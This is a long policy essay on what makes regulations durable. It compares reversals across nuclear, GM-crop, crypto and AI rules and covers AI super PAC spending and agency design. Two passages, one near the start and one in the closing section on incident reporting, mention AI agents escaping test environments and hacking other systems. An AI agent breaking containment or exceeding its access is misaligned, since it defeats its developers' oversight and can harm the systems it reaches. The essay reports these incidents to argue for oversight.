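The closest thing to a test of California's approach is a case over another of its laws, which requires companies to disclose the data they used to train their models. xAI asked a federal court to block the law early in the case, and the court refused. The company appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has defended the ruling by arguing that transparency serves an important public interest. If the appeals court agrees, SB 53 will look safer from legal challenge, since it too mainly requires disclosure. But the ruling is not a final judgment, and a court might treat a description of training data differently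 from a company's published views on catastrophic risk.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The EU AI Act contains the strongest AI safety rules now in force, but it exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach.

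### What legislators cut and what they kept

The American laws first lost the provisions that held companies responsible for results. California dropped the duty to prevent critical harm, New York dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Colorado dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. Colorado's compromise also collapsed over liability in 2025. Penalties in the laws on frontier models shrank at the same time, with New York's maximum falling to a tenth of the original.

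Every jurisdiction kept some form of disclosure requirement. Developers in California and New York must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, companies in Colorado must explain their decisions, and developers in the EU must document their models. Legislators still made small concessions on disclosure. For example, the Digital Omnibus gave existing systems a few more months to start marking AI-generated content.

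A disclosure duty costs companies little, and it is hard to campaign openly against telling the public about a danger. It may also have lasted because it barely restricts what companies can release. A company can comply with SB 53 and still release a model that alarms its own safety staff, as long as it has described the risk truthfully and followed its own framework. Whether disclosure is worth keeping depends on what regulators, customers and courts do with the information, and the American laws on frontier models have been in force for less than a year.

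The European rules for the most capable models are the main exception to this pattern, because they require developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. They apply to few companies, most of them American, so European governments had less reason to protect their own industry from them. The high-risk rules, by contrast, apply to banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state. Colorado also delayed its similarly broad law before cutting its requirements.

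## Does the charge of protecting incumbents cause reversals?

Critics often accuse rules of protecting large companies, but that does not show that the accusation helps to get rules reversed. The four fields offer a rough test. If the accusation is effective, rules that faced it should have been reversed more often than rules that did not, and the changes should have favoured small companies.

### Counting 22 measures

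The table below covers enacted measures that restricted what companies could do. It leaves out bills that never became law, such as California's SB 1047 and the crypto bill that FTX supported. It also leaves out cuts made to bills before a governor signed them, as in New York.

The charge counts as prominent if one of the main public arguments of officials or organised opponents was that the measure favoured established companies over new or small ones. General complaints about cost or innovation do not count. A hostile government counts as having taken office if, after the measure was adopted, its opponents gained control of a body that could undo it. A measure counts as reversed if a government had repealed, replaced, weakened, delayed, preempted or stopped enforcing it by early December 2026, and that change still stood. Proposals to loosen a rule do not count. A question mark means someone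 else could reasonably code the entry differently.

| Measure | Legal form | Charge prominent | Hostile government | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor licensing rules | Regulation | Yes | Yes | Standing?, with a second path added |
| ALARA radiation duty | Regulation | No | Yes | Standing, removal proposed |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2002 | Statute | No | Yes | Standing?, carried out after delays |
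| Swedish nuclear phase-out, 1980 | Parliamentary resolution | No | Yes | Reversed: abandoned |
| Belgian nuclear phase-out, 2003 | Statute | No | Yes | Reversed: repealed |
| USDA rules on GM crops, 1987 | Regulation | Yes? | Yes | Standing, restored by a court |
| EU rules on ordinary GM crops | EU law | No | No | Standing |
| EU GM rules as applied to gene-edited plants | EU law | No? | No | Reversed: weakened from 2028 |
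| Vermont's GM labels | State statute | No | No | Reversed: preempted |
| BitLicense | State regulation | Yes | No | Standing |
| SAB 121 | Staff guidance | Yes? | Yes | Reversed: withdrawn |
| SEC suits against unregistered crypto exchanges | Enforcement policy | No | Yes | Reversed: dropped |
| Crypto tax reporting, July 2024 | Regulation | No | Yes | Standing |
| Crypto tax reporting, December 2024 | Regulation | No | Yes | Reversed: cancelled |
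| MiCA | EU regulation | No | No | Standing |
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | Yes? | Yes | Reversed: revoked |
| AI chip export rule | Regulation | No | Yes | Reversed: dropped |
| SB 53 | State statute | Yes | No | Standing |
| RAISE Act | State statute | Yes? | No | Standing, starts January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | State statute | Yes | No | Reversed: replaced |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | EU regulation | No? | No | Standing |
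| EU high-risk AI rules | EU regulation | No | No | Reversed: delayed |

Half of the 22 measures were reversed. Those that faced the charge did slightly better than the rest.

| Group | Reversed, all 22 measures | Reversed, without the eight doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Charge prominent | 3 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Charge not prominent | 8 of 14 | 7 of 11 |
| Hostile government took office | 7 of 12 | 5 of 7 |
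| No hostile government | 4 of 10 | 3 of 7 |

Measures accused of protecting incumbents were reversed less often than other measures, whether or not a hostile government took office. When one did, two of the four accused measures were reversed, compared with five of the eight others. When none did, one of the four accused measures was reversed, compared with three of the six others.

But these results depend on a few judgement calls. SAB 121's critics complained of being shut out of a market, but they were large banks. Investors aimed the charge more at Biden's AI policy in general than at the order itself. USDA raised the burden on small developers only as a question in a notice. If we code every doubtful entry in the way that most favours a link between the charge and measures being reversed, the pattern flips, and five of the seven measures that faced the charge fell, compared with seven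 of the other 15.

These fractions are not probabilities, because the table includes only measures that people fought over and omits the thousands of rules that no one noticed. The measures also depend on one another. Eight of the 12 hostile takeovers are the same event, Trump's return to office in January 2025, which also produced five of the 11 reversals. Political strategies spread between fields too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes AI investors drawing on the crypto industry's success in the 2024 elections. The table therefore contains far fewer than 22 independent tests, and it can at most cast doubt on the idea that the charge usually causes a reversal.

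### What else could explain the reversals

Partisan turnover best explains the timing of the American federal reversals. The new administration revoked Biden's AI order on its first day and abandoned the chip export rule within four months. The charge of protecting incumbents was prominent against only one of these measures. But turnover alone is not enough to cause a reversal, since five measures remained in place after their opponents took power.

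Demand for the product could explain several of the European reversals. Sweden and Belgium gave up their nuclear phase-outs because they wanted the electricity, and the EU delayed its high-risk AI rules mostly because it feared falling behind other economies. Accidents have tended to restore safety rules. Fukushima led Germany's government to reinstate the phase-out it had just postponed, and the AI incidents of 2026 helped bring back federal testing of models.

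Lawsuits helped to restore some rules and undo others. A judge restored the old USDA rules against the department's wishes. Two years of complaints about its effects on small companies and innovation had delayed Colorado's law by only five months, but the legislature replaced it within five weeks of xAI's lawsuit. The Justice Department's argument in that case did not concern competition.

If concern for newcomers had driven these reversals, governments would likely have exempted small companies and kept the rest of each rule. Biden's reporting duty applied only to extremely large training runs, so revoking it relieved some of the richest developers in the world. Colorado's replacement law dropped a general exemption for small businesses. Withdrawing SAB 121 did let new competitors into the crypto custody market, but the main ones were banks.

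The charge's influence is clearer in rules that governments wrote or kept, such as the NRC's licensing path for new reactor designs and the relief for smaller companies in SB 53 and the GENIUS Act.

### Fairshake and the crypto money

Organised money is harder to rule out. The crypto industry's main super PAC is Fairshake. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Crypto committees raised $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent $133 million, according to DL News, which doubted that many people had voted on crypto and credited the money instead.

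Fairshake claimed that 91 per cent of its candidates won that year, and it took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Molly White, a critic of the industry who tracks its spending, explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake achieves such win rates by spreading fairly small sums across races that its candidates were always going to win. In 2026 it claimed 86 victories in 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates. Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

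Fairshake's spending does not explain the crypto reversals of 2025 very well. Both chambers of Congress had voted to cancel SAB 121 in May 2024, six months before the election victories that made Fairshake feared. The officials who withdrew SAB 121 and dropped the lawsuits worked for a new president's appointees and did not face voters themselves.

Fairshake probably had more influence on Congress. White thinks much of its power came from legislators' fear of it, which may help explain why so many Democrats voted to cancel the second tax rule or supported the stablecoin bill. But that fear had limits. In September 2026, every Senate Democrat voted against taking up the CLARITY Act, even though Fairshake was spending heavily on the midterms.

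### Leading the Future and its rivals

Leading the Future, the AI industry's version of Fairshake, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. NOTUS (2026) reports that the committee and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was also among the largest donors.

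Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Amodei was therefore paying to support strict rules while the president of another leading AI developer was paying to fight them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation serves incumbents as a group, though it could still serve Anthropic.

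The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores without electing an opponent of safety rules. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) also casts doubt on whether the result would scare future candidates away from supporting such rules.

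Leading the Future did well in the primaries. Of its 28 candidates, 25 had won, with two races still to come, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But the AI committees became much more cautious after Bores's defeat. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest, which she lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

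Stan puts the committees' total spending at $79 million across 68 seats and reports that most Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. These losses included candidates backed by Public First, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than anyone's position on AI. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

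The money may even have hurt its donors. After the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reported that spending by the AI and crypto industries had become a campaign issue. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats win. The popular backlash of 2026 was against the AI industry, not attempts to regulate it.

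### What voters want

According to Patashnik, most backlashes combine public anger with encouragement from elites. The campaign against AI safety rules has had plenty of elite encouragement but little public anger. In an early 2026 survey for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77 per cent), independents (72) and Republicans (53) said it had done too little.

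Other questions produced similar results. Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In September, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Republican politicians have sometimes gone against their own voters. In a poll published by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*), Republicans opposed a ten-year block on state AI laws by 50 per cent to 31. The Republican House passed the block anyway. We would expect this if donors and party leaders, rather than voters, were driving the resistance to AI rules.

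Support for rules in general may not protect a particular rule, because voters can want strict rules and still distrust the people who would enforce them. Party loyalty already affects how people judge the government's performance. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73 per cent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. The 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, more Democrats than Republicans now doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions.

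### Does the argument change minds?

The best experimental evidence comes from climate policy. Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025), in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, surveyed 2,000 Americans in February 2023. They told 800 of them that new climate rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might shut down, and easier on large ones. They told another 800 that the rules would be especially costly for heavy polluters, some of which might shut down, and easier on cleaner companies. The remaining 400 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for climate regulation on a seven-point scale.

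Both texts mentioned costs and closures, so the comparison shows the effect of describing the victims as small companies instead of heavy polluters. Support was lower among people who read about small companies, by 0.57 points among those with a negative view of big corporations and 0.31 points among those with a positive view. The difference between these two reductions was statistically significant only after adjusting for other characteristics. The small-company text also reduced support compared with reading nothing.

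The charge made people somewhat more likely to think the rules would hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. It also made them more worried about their own jobs, but working for a small company did not clearly strengthen the effect. Menon and colleagues therefore think a sense of unfairness explains more than self-interest does. This would make the charge useful to opponents of a rule, since Americans like small businesses and distrust large ones.

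The charge probably looks stronger in the experiment than it would be in a real campaign, because nobody argued back, people answered immediately, and they took the claim about small companies as fact. The text also didn't accuse large companies of wanting the rules, so the experiment tested concern about small firms more than suspicion of regulatory capture.

Polls on SB 1047 show how much the wording can matter. In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce asked voters about a law that would make "small startup companies" pay fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars. The American Prospect reports that 28 per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it. The bill would have exempted most start-ups, so the question misdescribed it. Three polls that summer by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59 to 70 per cent support.

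AIPI then wrote a question with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. The question included the supporters' case and the critics' fears that the bill would centralise power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which the critics considered essential for competition. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 per cent of voters supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Asked which worried them more, 54 per cent chose bad actors using AI and 31 per cent chose the concentration of power in large technology companies.

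These were separate polls, not a randomised experiment, so differences in timing and method could explain part of the gap. They still suggest that the charge persuades voters when they hear only about the costs to start-ups, and loses most of its effect when they also hear about the danger. Newsom vetoed the bill about two weeks after the joint poll, so a majority in a survey may have little effect on a governor.

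### How much the charge matters

The charge could matter a lot even if it moves few voters, because it can divide the politicians who would normally support a rule. A Democrat who doesn't want to defend large technology companies can oppose a safety bill on behalf of start-ups. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. An earlier version of the bill had passed the state Senate by 32 votes to one, so its opponents needed a split among Democrats. If the charge has most of its effect before bills become law, a table of enacted measures won't show it.

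Colorado is the best example among the reversals. When Governor Polis and the law's sponsor promised to revise it, they cited local companies' complaints about costs. Without those complaints, the legislature might have let the law take effect unchanged.

But many of those who made the charge had other reasons to oppose the rules. Chamber of Progress complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill discriminated against start-ups, but the group is a trade association whose backers have included Google and Amazon. The American Prospect points out that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator spoke for "little tech" while both held stakes in OpenAI, which also opposed the bill. If the bill had protected OpenAI from competition, these investors would have been campaigning against their own stakes in the company. They may have cared more about their many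 smaller companies, but a general dislike of regulation is a simpler explanation for the behaviour of all these opponents.

The response to concessions supports the same conclusion. SB 53's exemption for small companies did not satisfy Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Meta did become less hostile, but the only concession that benefited them was the lighter duties.

Most of the reversals would probably have happened without the charge. Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke Biden's AI order, and the 2024 Republican platform attacked it for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. SAB 121 was unpopular in both parties, and the new SEC was abandoning the old one's crypto policy anyway. In Colorado, the charge plausibly helped to start the reversal, but a lawsuit completed it. On this evidence, the charge does more to block bills and shape exemptions than to overturn laws already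 passed.

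## Which design features helped rules survive

Rebutting the charge that a rule protects incumbents may not be enough to save it, so its supporters need other ways to make it last. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) advise analysts to ask in advance whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support. They offer a checklist of warning signs and apply it to the Affordable Care Act.

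It is hard to tell which features protect a rule, because popular rules tend to get the strongest protection and might have lasted without it. Foster makes this point about executive orders, but it applies more widely. Jordan and Moore (2022), in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, add that some policies become locked in through a series of small decisions, without anyone planning it. They find no convincing evidence on how often policymakers make policies durable on purpose.

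### Legal form

The 22 measures from the four fields give a mixed picture of how much legal form matters.

| Legal form | Reversed |
|---|---|
| National and state statutes | 3 of 6 |
| EU laws | 2 of 5 |
| Regulations | 2 of 7 |
| Orders, guidance, resolutions and enforcement policies | 4 of 4 |

Every measure in the last row fell, as expected, because a single office or vote could undo it. But statutes did worse than regulations, even though regulations are legally easier to repeal. The numbers are tiny, and the three statutes that fell, in Belgium, Vermont and Colorado, had little in common. Both regulations that fell dated from Biden's last weeks in office. None of the six statutes was a US federal law, so the table provides no evidence of how much protection the Senate's 60-vote rule gives.

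Voluntary pledges are weaker still. Jordan and Moore counted 58 EU climate policy instruments adopted between 1992 and 2019, of which 48 were still in force at the end of that period. Only three of those adopted before 2015 lasted less than five years, and all three were voluntary agreements, on dishwashers, televisions and water heaters. The EU dropped only one of the 25 instruments aimed mainly at greenhouse gases, a voluntary agreement with carmakers. It replaced that agreement with a binding regulation in 2009, so a failed pledge can still lead to a stronger rule.

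To pass a statute, legislators may have to give up the provisions that mattered most, as California's did between SB 1047 and SB 53. Correcting any drafting mistake then requires another statute.

### Independent agencies after the rulings of June 2026

Even a statute needs officials to apply it. Congress has often tried to protect those officials from a hostile president by giving them fixed terms, reserving seats for both parties and writing detailed instructions into law.

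The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups ask for this protection when they win because they expect to lose power later. But the protection makes agencies worse at their jobs. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the essay, the winners accept rigid procedures they would never choose on technical grounds. The losers want the agency to fail, so they bargain for ways to delay and appeal its decisions. In Moe's account, business groups got workplace safety regulation split up through this kind of bargaining. An agency can therefore last for decades partly because its opponents have made it too weak to harm their interests.

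Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that those insulated from the president lasted significantly longer. A new majority could repeal the insulation too, but Lewis argues that insulated agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. Congress may also insulate the agencies it values most, and those might have lasted anyway.

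The best-known form of insulation, a legal limit on the president's power to dismiss commissioners, lost most of its force on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress restrict such dismissals. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners Trump had fired, pointed out that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision when it designed other agencies. The Court treated this as a further reason to overrule it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause.

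On the same day, the Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold the protection of Federal Reserve governors, citing the history of the early national banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far. A new AI commission would have no such history, so if it wrote binding rules and sued companies, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members without cause.

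Before the ruling, Trump had already dismissed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June.

Congress can still require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts. The effect would depend on whether the law counts all seats or only sitting members. Suppose a commission has five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needs a four-fifths majority to repeal or change a rule. If the law counts only sitting members, the president can fire the other two, and the remaining three can repeal the rule by three votes to none. If it counts all five seats, those three could not repeal the rule, but they could not update it either. For most of 2025, the National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases, after Trump fired one of them.

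The ruling concerns the president's power, so states can still insulate their own regulators as far as their constitutions allow.

### Protected funding

A government can also weaken a regulator by cutting its funding. The Niskanen Center reports Stuart Kasdin's finding that programmes tend to survive better when they work through the tax code or as entitlements, neither of which normally needs a yearly vote on spending. Fees offer a regulator similar protection. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, so cutting its staff saves taxpayers little.

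Protected funding did little for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 its new acting director declined to request any money for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the maximum it can draw by almost half. Protected funding helps an agency whose leaders want to use it, and since *Slaughter* the president has more control over who those leaders are.

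A regulator funded by fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them, and a flat fee burdens small applicants most. Congress lowered the NRC's fees for advanced reactors partly for that reason.

### The duty to give reasons

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. It expected most carmakers to choose automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The insurer State Farm joined a lawsuit against the decision.

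The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. The Transportation Department had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because people could detach the belts. The Court said the department should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. The department issued a new rule the following year. The ruling kept the question open until the rule's supporters won over Congress, which required airbags by statute in 1991.

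The same duty brought back USDA's old rules on GM crops, partly because of the department's own earlier warnings. This suggests that anyone writing a safety rule could require the agency to publish evidence about the hazard regularly, so that a later government that wants to repeal the rule will have to deal with that evidence in court.

An agency's duty to justify a change in policy is limited. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that an agency must have good reasons for the change but need not show that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. Since 2024 judges have also interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency. A government can therefore argue that the law never authorised the rule, and if the judge agrees, it avoids much of the dispute about evidence.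 Some rules also fall outside the ordinary procedure, as the chip export rule did.

The duty also hinders supporters of strict rules, because it slows down an agency that wants to tighten a rule. It also encourages agencies to issue guidance instead of rules, and the next government can withdraw guidance in a day.

### Exemptions for small companies

Exempting a group from a rule can end its opposition. *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of Patashnik's work, discusses the broader category of "side payments", concessions that win votes for a bill and later make the law easier to accept. She warns that they can also defeat a reform. A climate bill failed in 2008 partly because its sponsors had added so many of them.

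Among the AI laws, SB 53 is the strongest evidence that exemptions help rules survive, but it also dropped the duties that large companies disliked. Colorado's 2024 law had an exemption and was still replaced, and the new law passed almost unanimously without one.

Exemptions seem to make a rule fairer more than they help it survive. They also leave gaps in its coverage, and a rule that covers only five companies can lose most of its influential supporters if those five turn against it.

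### Groups that will defend the rule

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik follows several American reforms after they passed and argues that the ones that last break up the old policy arrangements and change the politics around them. His clearest example of success is airline deregulation. Once the Civil Aeronautics Board had closed and airlines had reorganised their routes, no protected industry was left waiting for the old system to return.

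The 1986 tax reform removed special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. It did nothing to stop members of Congress from doing favours for particular industries, and Kamarck cites a presidential panel that counted more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005. A 1996 law cut farm subsidies, but when crop prices fell, Congress restored much of the money within six years.

An expansion of Medicare in 1988 did even worse, and Congress repealed most of it in 1989. It charged older people higher premiums, and many of the wealthier ones already had the coverage they were now paying for. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, older people also had to pay at once for benefits they would receive later. AI safety rules also impose costs before their benefits arrive, though companies pay those costs instead of voters.

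These cases are discouraging for safety regulation. Deregulation can break up the groups that supported the old system, but a safety rule normally leaves the regulated companies in business, and they still have the same reason to want it weakened. Kamarck gives one encouraging example. She helped set up a commission on aviation safety after an airliner crashed in 1996, and its 1997 report recommended changes that the industry and the regulator resisted. Ten years later the New York Times partly credited those changes for a large improvement in airline safety. Airlines had their own reasons to prevent crashes, so this does not prove that the reforms created their own defenders.

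An AI rule could gain some defenders by giving organised groups something they need. State Farm had a reason to sue over airbags because insurers pay for injuries. Companies that buy AI systems might similarly value reports of failures, and auditors would certainly value mandatory audits. But auditors would also resist replacing the audits with something cheaper, even if it worked better.

### Money already spent on compliance

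A company that has already paid to comply with a rule gains less from its repeal, though how much less depends on whether the cost comes once or every year. The large textile firms that stopped fighting the cotton dust standard are the usual example.

Suppose a factory must spend $10 million on filters and then $200,000 a year to run them. Repeal would save it $12 million over ten years before it buys the filters, but only $2 million afterwards. If an AI developer must instead pay an auditor $1.2 million a year, the ten-year cost is the same, but repeal after the first year would still save the developer $10.8 million.

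Most AI safety duties, such as testing, reporting and auditing, cost money every year, so a company's past spending on them should do little to protect the rules. Secure data centres are closer to a one-time investment, so past spending on them should protect the rules more. The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules fits this reasoning, since it went ahead even though some companies had already prepared.

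Legislators can strengthen the effect by creating an asset that repeal would destroy. The American acid rain programme, which Patashnik also counts as a success, gave power companies permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which they could sell. Kamarck stresses that the bargain outlasted the politicians who made it. But the permits had become almost worthless by 2012, after court rulings and stricter regulations disrupted the market. The bargain also created a barrier to entry, because existing plants received most of their permits free while new plants generally had to buy them.

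### The same duty in several jurisdictions

If several governments require the same thing, repeal by one of them saves companies very little. Suppose a developer spends $50,000 investigating an incident and $2,000 sending the report to each of three governments. Repeal by one government would save $2,000 of the $56,000 total. If each government demanded a separate $50,000 investigation, repeal by one would save a third of the total, and companies would have a much stronger reason to lobby for it.

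Crypto offers the best evidence that regulation survives better when more than one jurisdiction has rules. After the SEC withdrew, companies with customers in New York or the EU still had to follow the rules there. New York modeled the RAISE Act on California's SB 53, which should have a similar effect.

Vermont's food labelling law shows the risk of a state rule that affects companies beyond the state's borders, because manufacturers responded by asking Congress to preempt it. Matching laws weaken the complaint that companies face a patchwork of rules, but they also spread any mistakes in the shared text.

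### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to evaluate a rule at a set time. If nobody acts, the rule stays in force, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires. The two clauses therefore have very different effects when a legislature is divided or busy, though Jordan and Moore treat both as ways to keep a policy flexible.

In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme that required chemical plants to guard dangerous substances against terrorists. Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired three days after the House vote. Because the programme needed renewal, a small minority could end it. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons also expired without renewal, in 2004, although its opponents were far more numerous.

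Regular reviews helped the EU's carbon market survive for years before they made it effective. The 2003 law that created the market required a review, which led to a revised law in 2009, and the EU later added a reserve that automatically adjusts the supply of permits. The system is still in force. But permit prices were too low to cut emissions deeply until after further reforms in 2018, and Jordan and Moore judge that for most of its history the system was too big to dismantle and too weak to do its job.

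A scheduled review also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. A sunset clause can still be worth accepting when it wins the last few votes for a bill, but it is safer to attach it to one disputed provision than to the whole law.

### Private standards and mutual insurance

A president cannot revoke a private standard. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, can put pressure on plants because insurers use its grades. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers could play a similar role for AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

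A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 million. A safety measure that halves the risk is worth $50 million a year to society and $5 million to the owners, so they will not buy it if it costs $20 million. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year. The measure would cut that premium by $50 million, so the owners would buy it.

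This works only if the insurer can measure the risk and charges for it. Otherwise insurance increases the danger, because the insured company has less to fear from an accident. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, settled for superficial checks or even encouraged clients to hide information. He thinks insurers do best with rare catastrophes. He would have governments require the leading AI developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer, which its customers own. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone.

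INPO's example supports the idea, but AI developers do not yet seem to see their risks as shared in the way nuclear companies do. The scheme would also be exposed to politics, since Trout expects it to need a legal mandate, which a later government could repeal. If the leading developers owned the only insurer, a newcomer would have to buy compulsory cover from its competitors, which would be a much stronger barrier to entry than anything in SB 53.

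### The case against durable rules

Many rules shouldn't last, and the design features that help a good safety rule survive a hostile government also make a bad one harder for a sensible government to remove. Jordan and Moore cite the EU's Common Agricultural Policy as an example of how a locked-in policy can do harm.

Durable rules also bind people who never voted for them. A later majority that opposes a law may be too small to repeal it in the US Senate or the EU's Council. This objection to durability is stronger if, as Freitas-Groff argues, policies often last through inattention.

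Technical progress can also make a rule less effective. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year. After two years, a model as dangerous as one at the original threshold would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and would escape the rule. Political scientists call this drift, meaning that a rule no longer does what it was intended to do even though nobody has repealed it or weakened its text.

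The usual approach is to put the core duty in the statute and let officials adjust the details. Jordan and Moore use the political scientist Peter Hall's distinction between a policy's goals, its instruments, and the settings of those instruments. Goals seldom change, while settings change all the time. A duty to report serious incidents could last for decades even if the definition of a covered model changed every year.

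Letting officials adjust a threshold is a good answer to drift, but it also makes it easy for a hostile government to raise the threshold until the rule covers nobody. After *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss an official who refuses to do so. Moe observed that opponents of an agency want this kind of access to its decisions. Legislators can limit the damage by setting upper and lower bounds in the statute, requiring published reasons for each change, and keeping the old threshold in force until a new one is final.

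The reply also doesn't answer the democratic objection, because the core duty itself may turn out to be a mistake. Durability is therefore easier to justify for some duties than for others. Incident reports help governments find out whether their rules are working, and can show when the reporting duty itself has failed. Detailed technical requirements are riskier, as the NRC found when companies began to design reactors that weren't cooled by water.

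### One incident-reporting rule, two versions

Suppose the United States wants to require AI developers to report serious incidents, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, within 72 hours. The president could impose this duty by executive order (the fragile version), or Congress could enact it (the durable version). The table shows whether each expected advantage of the durable version is based on evidence from past cases or on inference.

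| Feature | Fragile version | Durable version | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order | Federal statute | Evidence that orders fall quickly; less on how well statutes hold |
| Expiry | Ends after three years unless renewed | Continues, with a review every three years | Evidence from the chemical security programme |
| Enforcement | One federal office | Federal office and state attorneys general | Evidence from crypto, where states kept acting |
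| Changes to the threshold | At the department's discretion | Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, with published reasons | Evidence that courts check reasons; inference about the bounds |
| Small developers | Same duties as large ones | Short form, with more detail required as revenue grows | Mostly inference; past results are mixed |
| Use of reports | Kept in a confidential file | Shared, without trade secrets, with insurers and business customers | Inference, with State Farm as a parallel |
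| Other jurisdictions | Separate federal form | One form that California, New York and the EU also accept | Inference about lobbying; some evidence from crypto |
| Funding | Yearly budget | Fees that rise with company size | Weak evidence, with a clear counterexample |

A president who opposes the rule can end the fragile version on the first day in office. Developers then stop reporting to the federal government, and few people will complain because few outside the government ever saw the reports.

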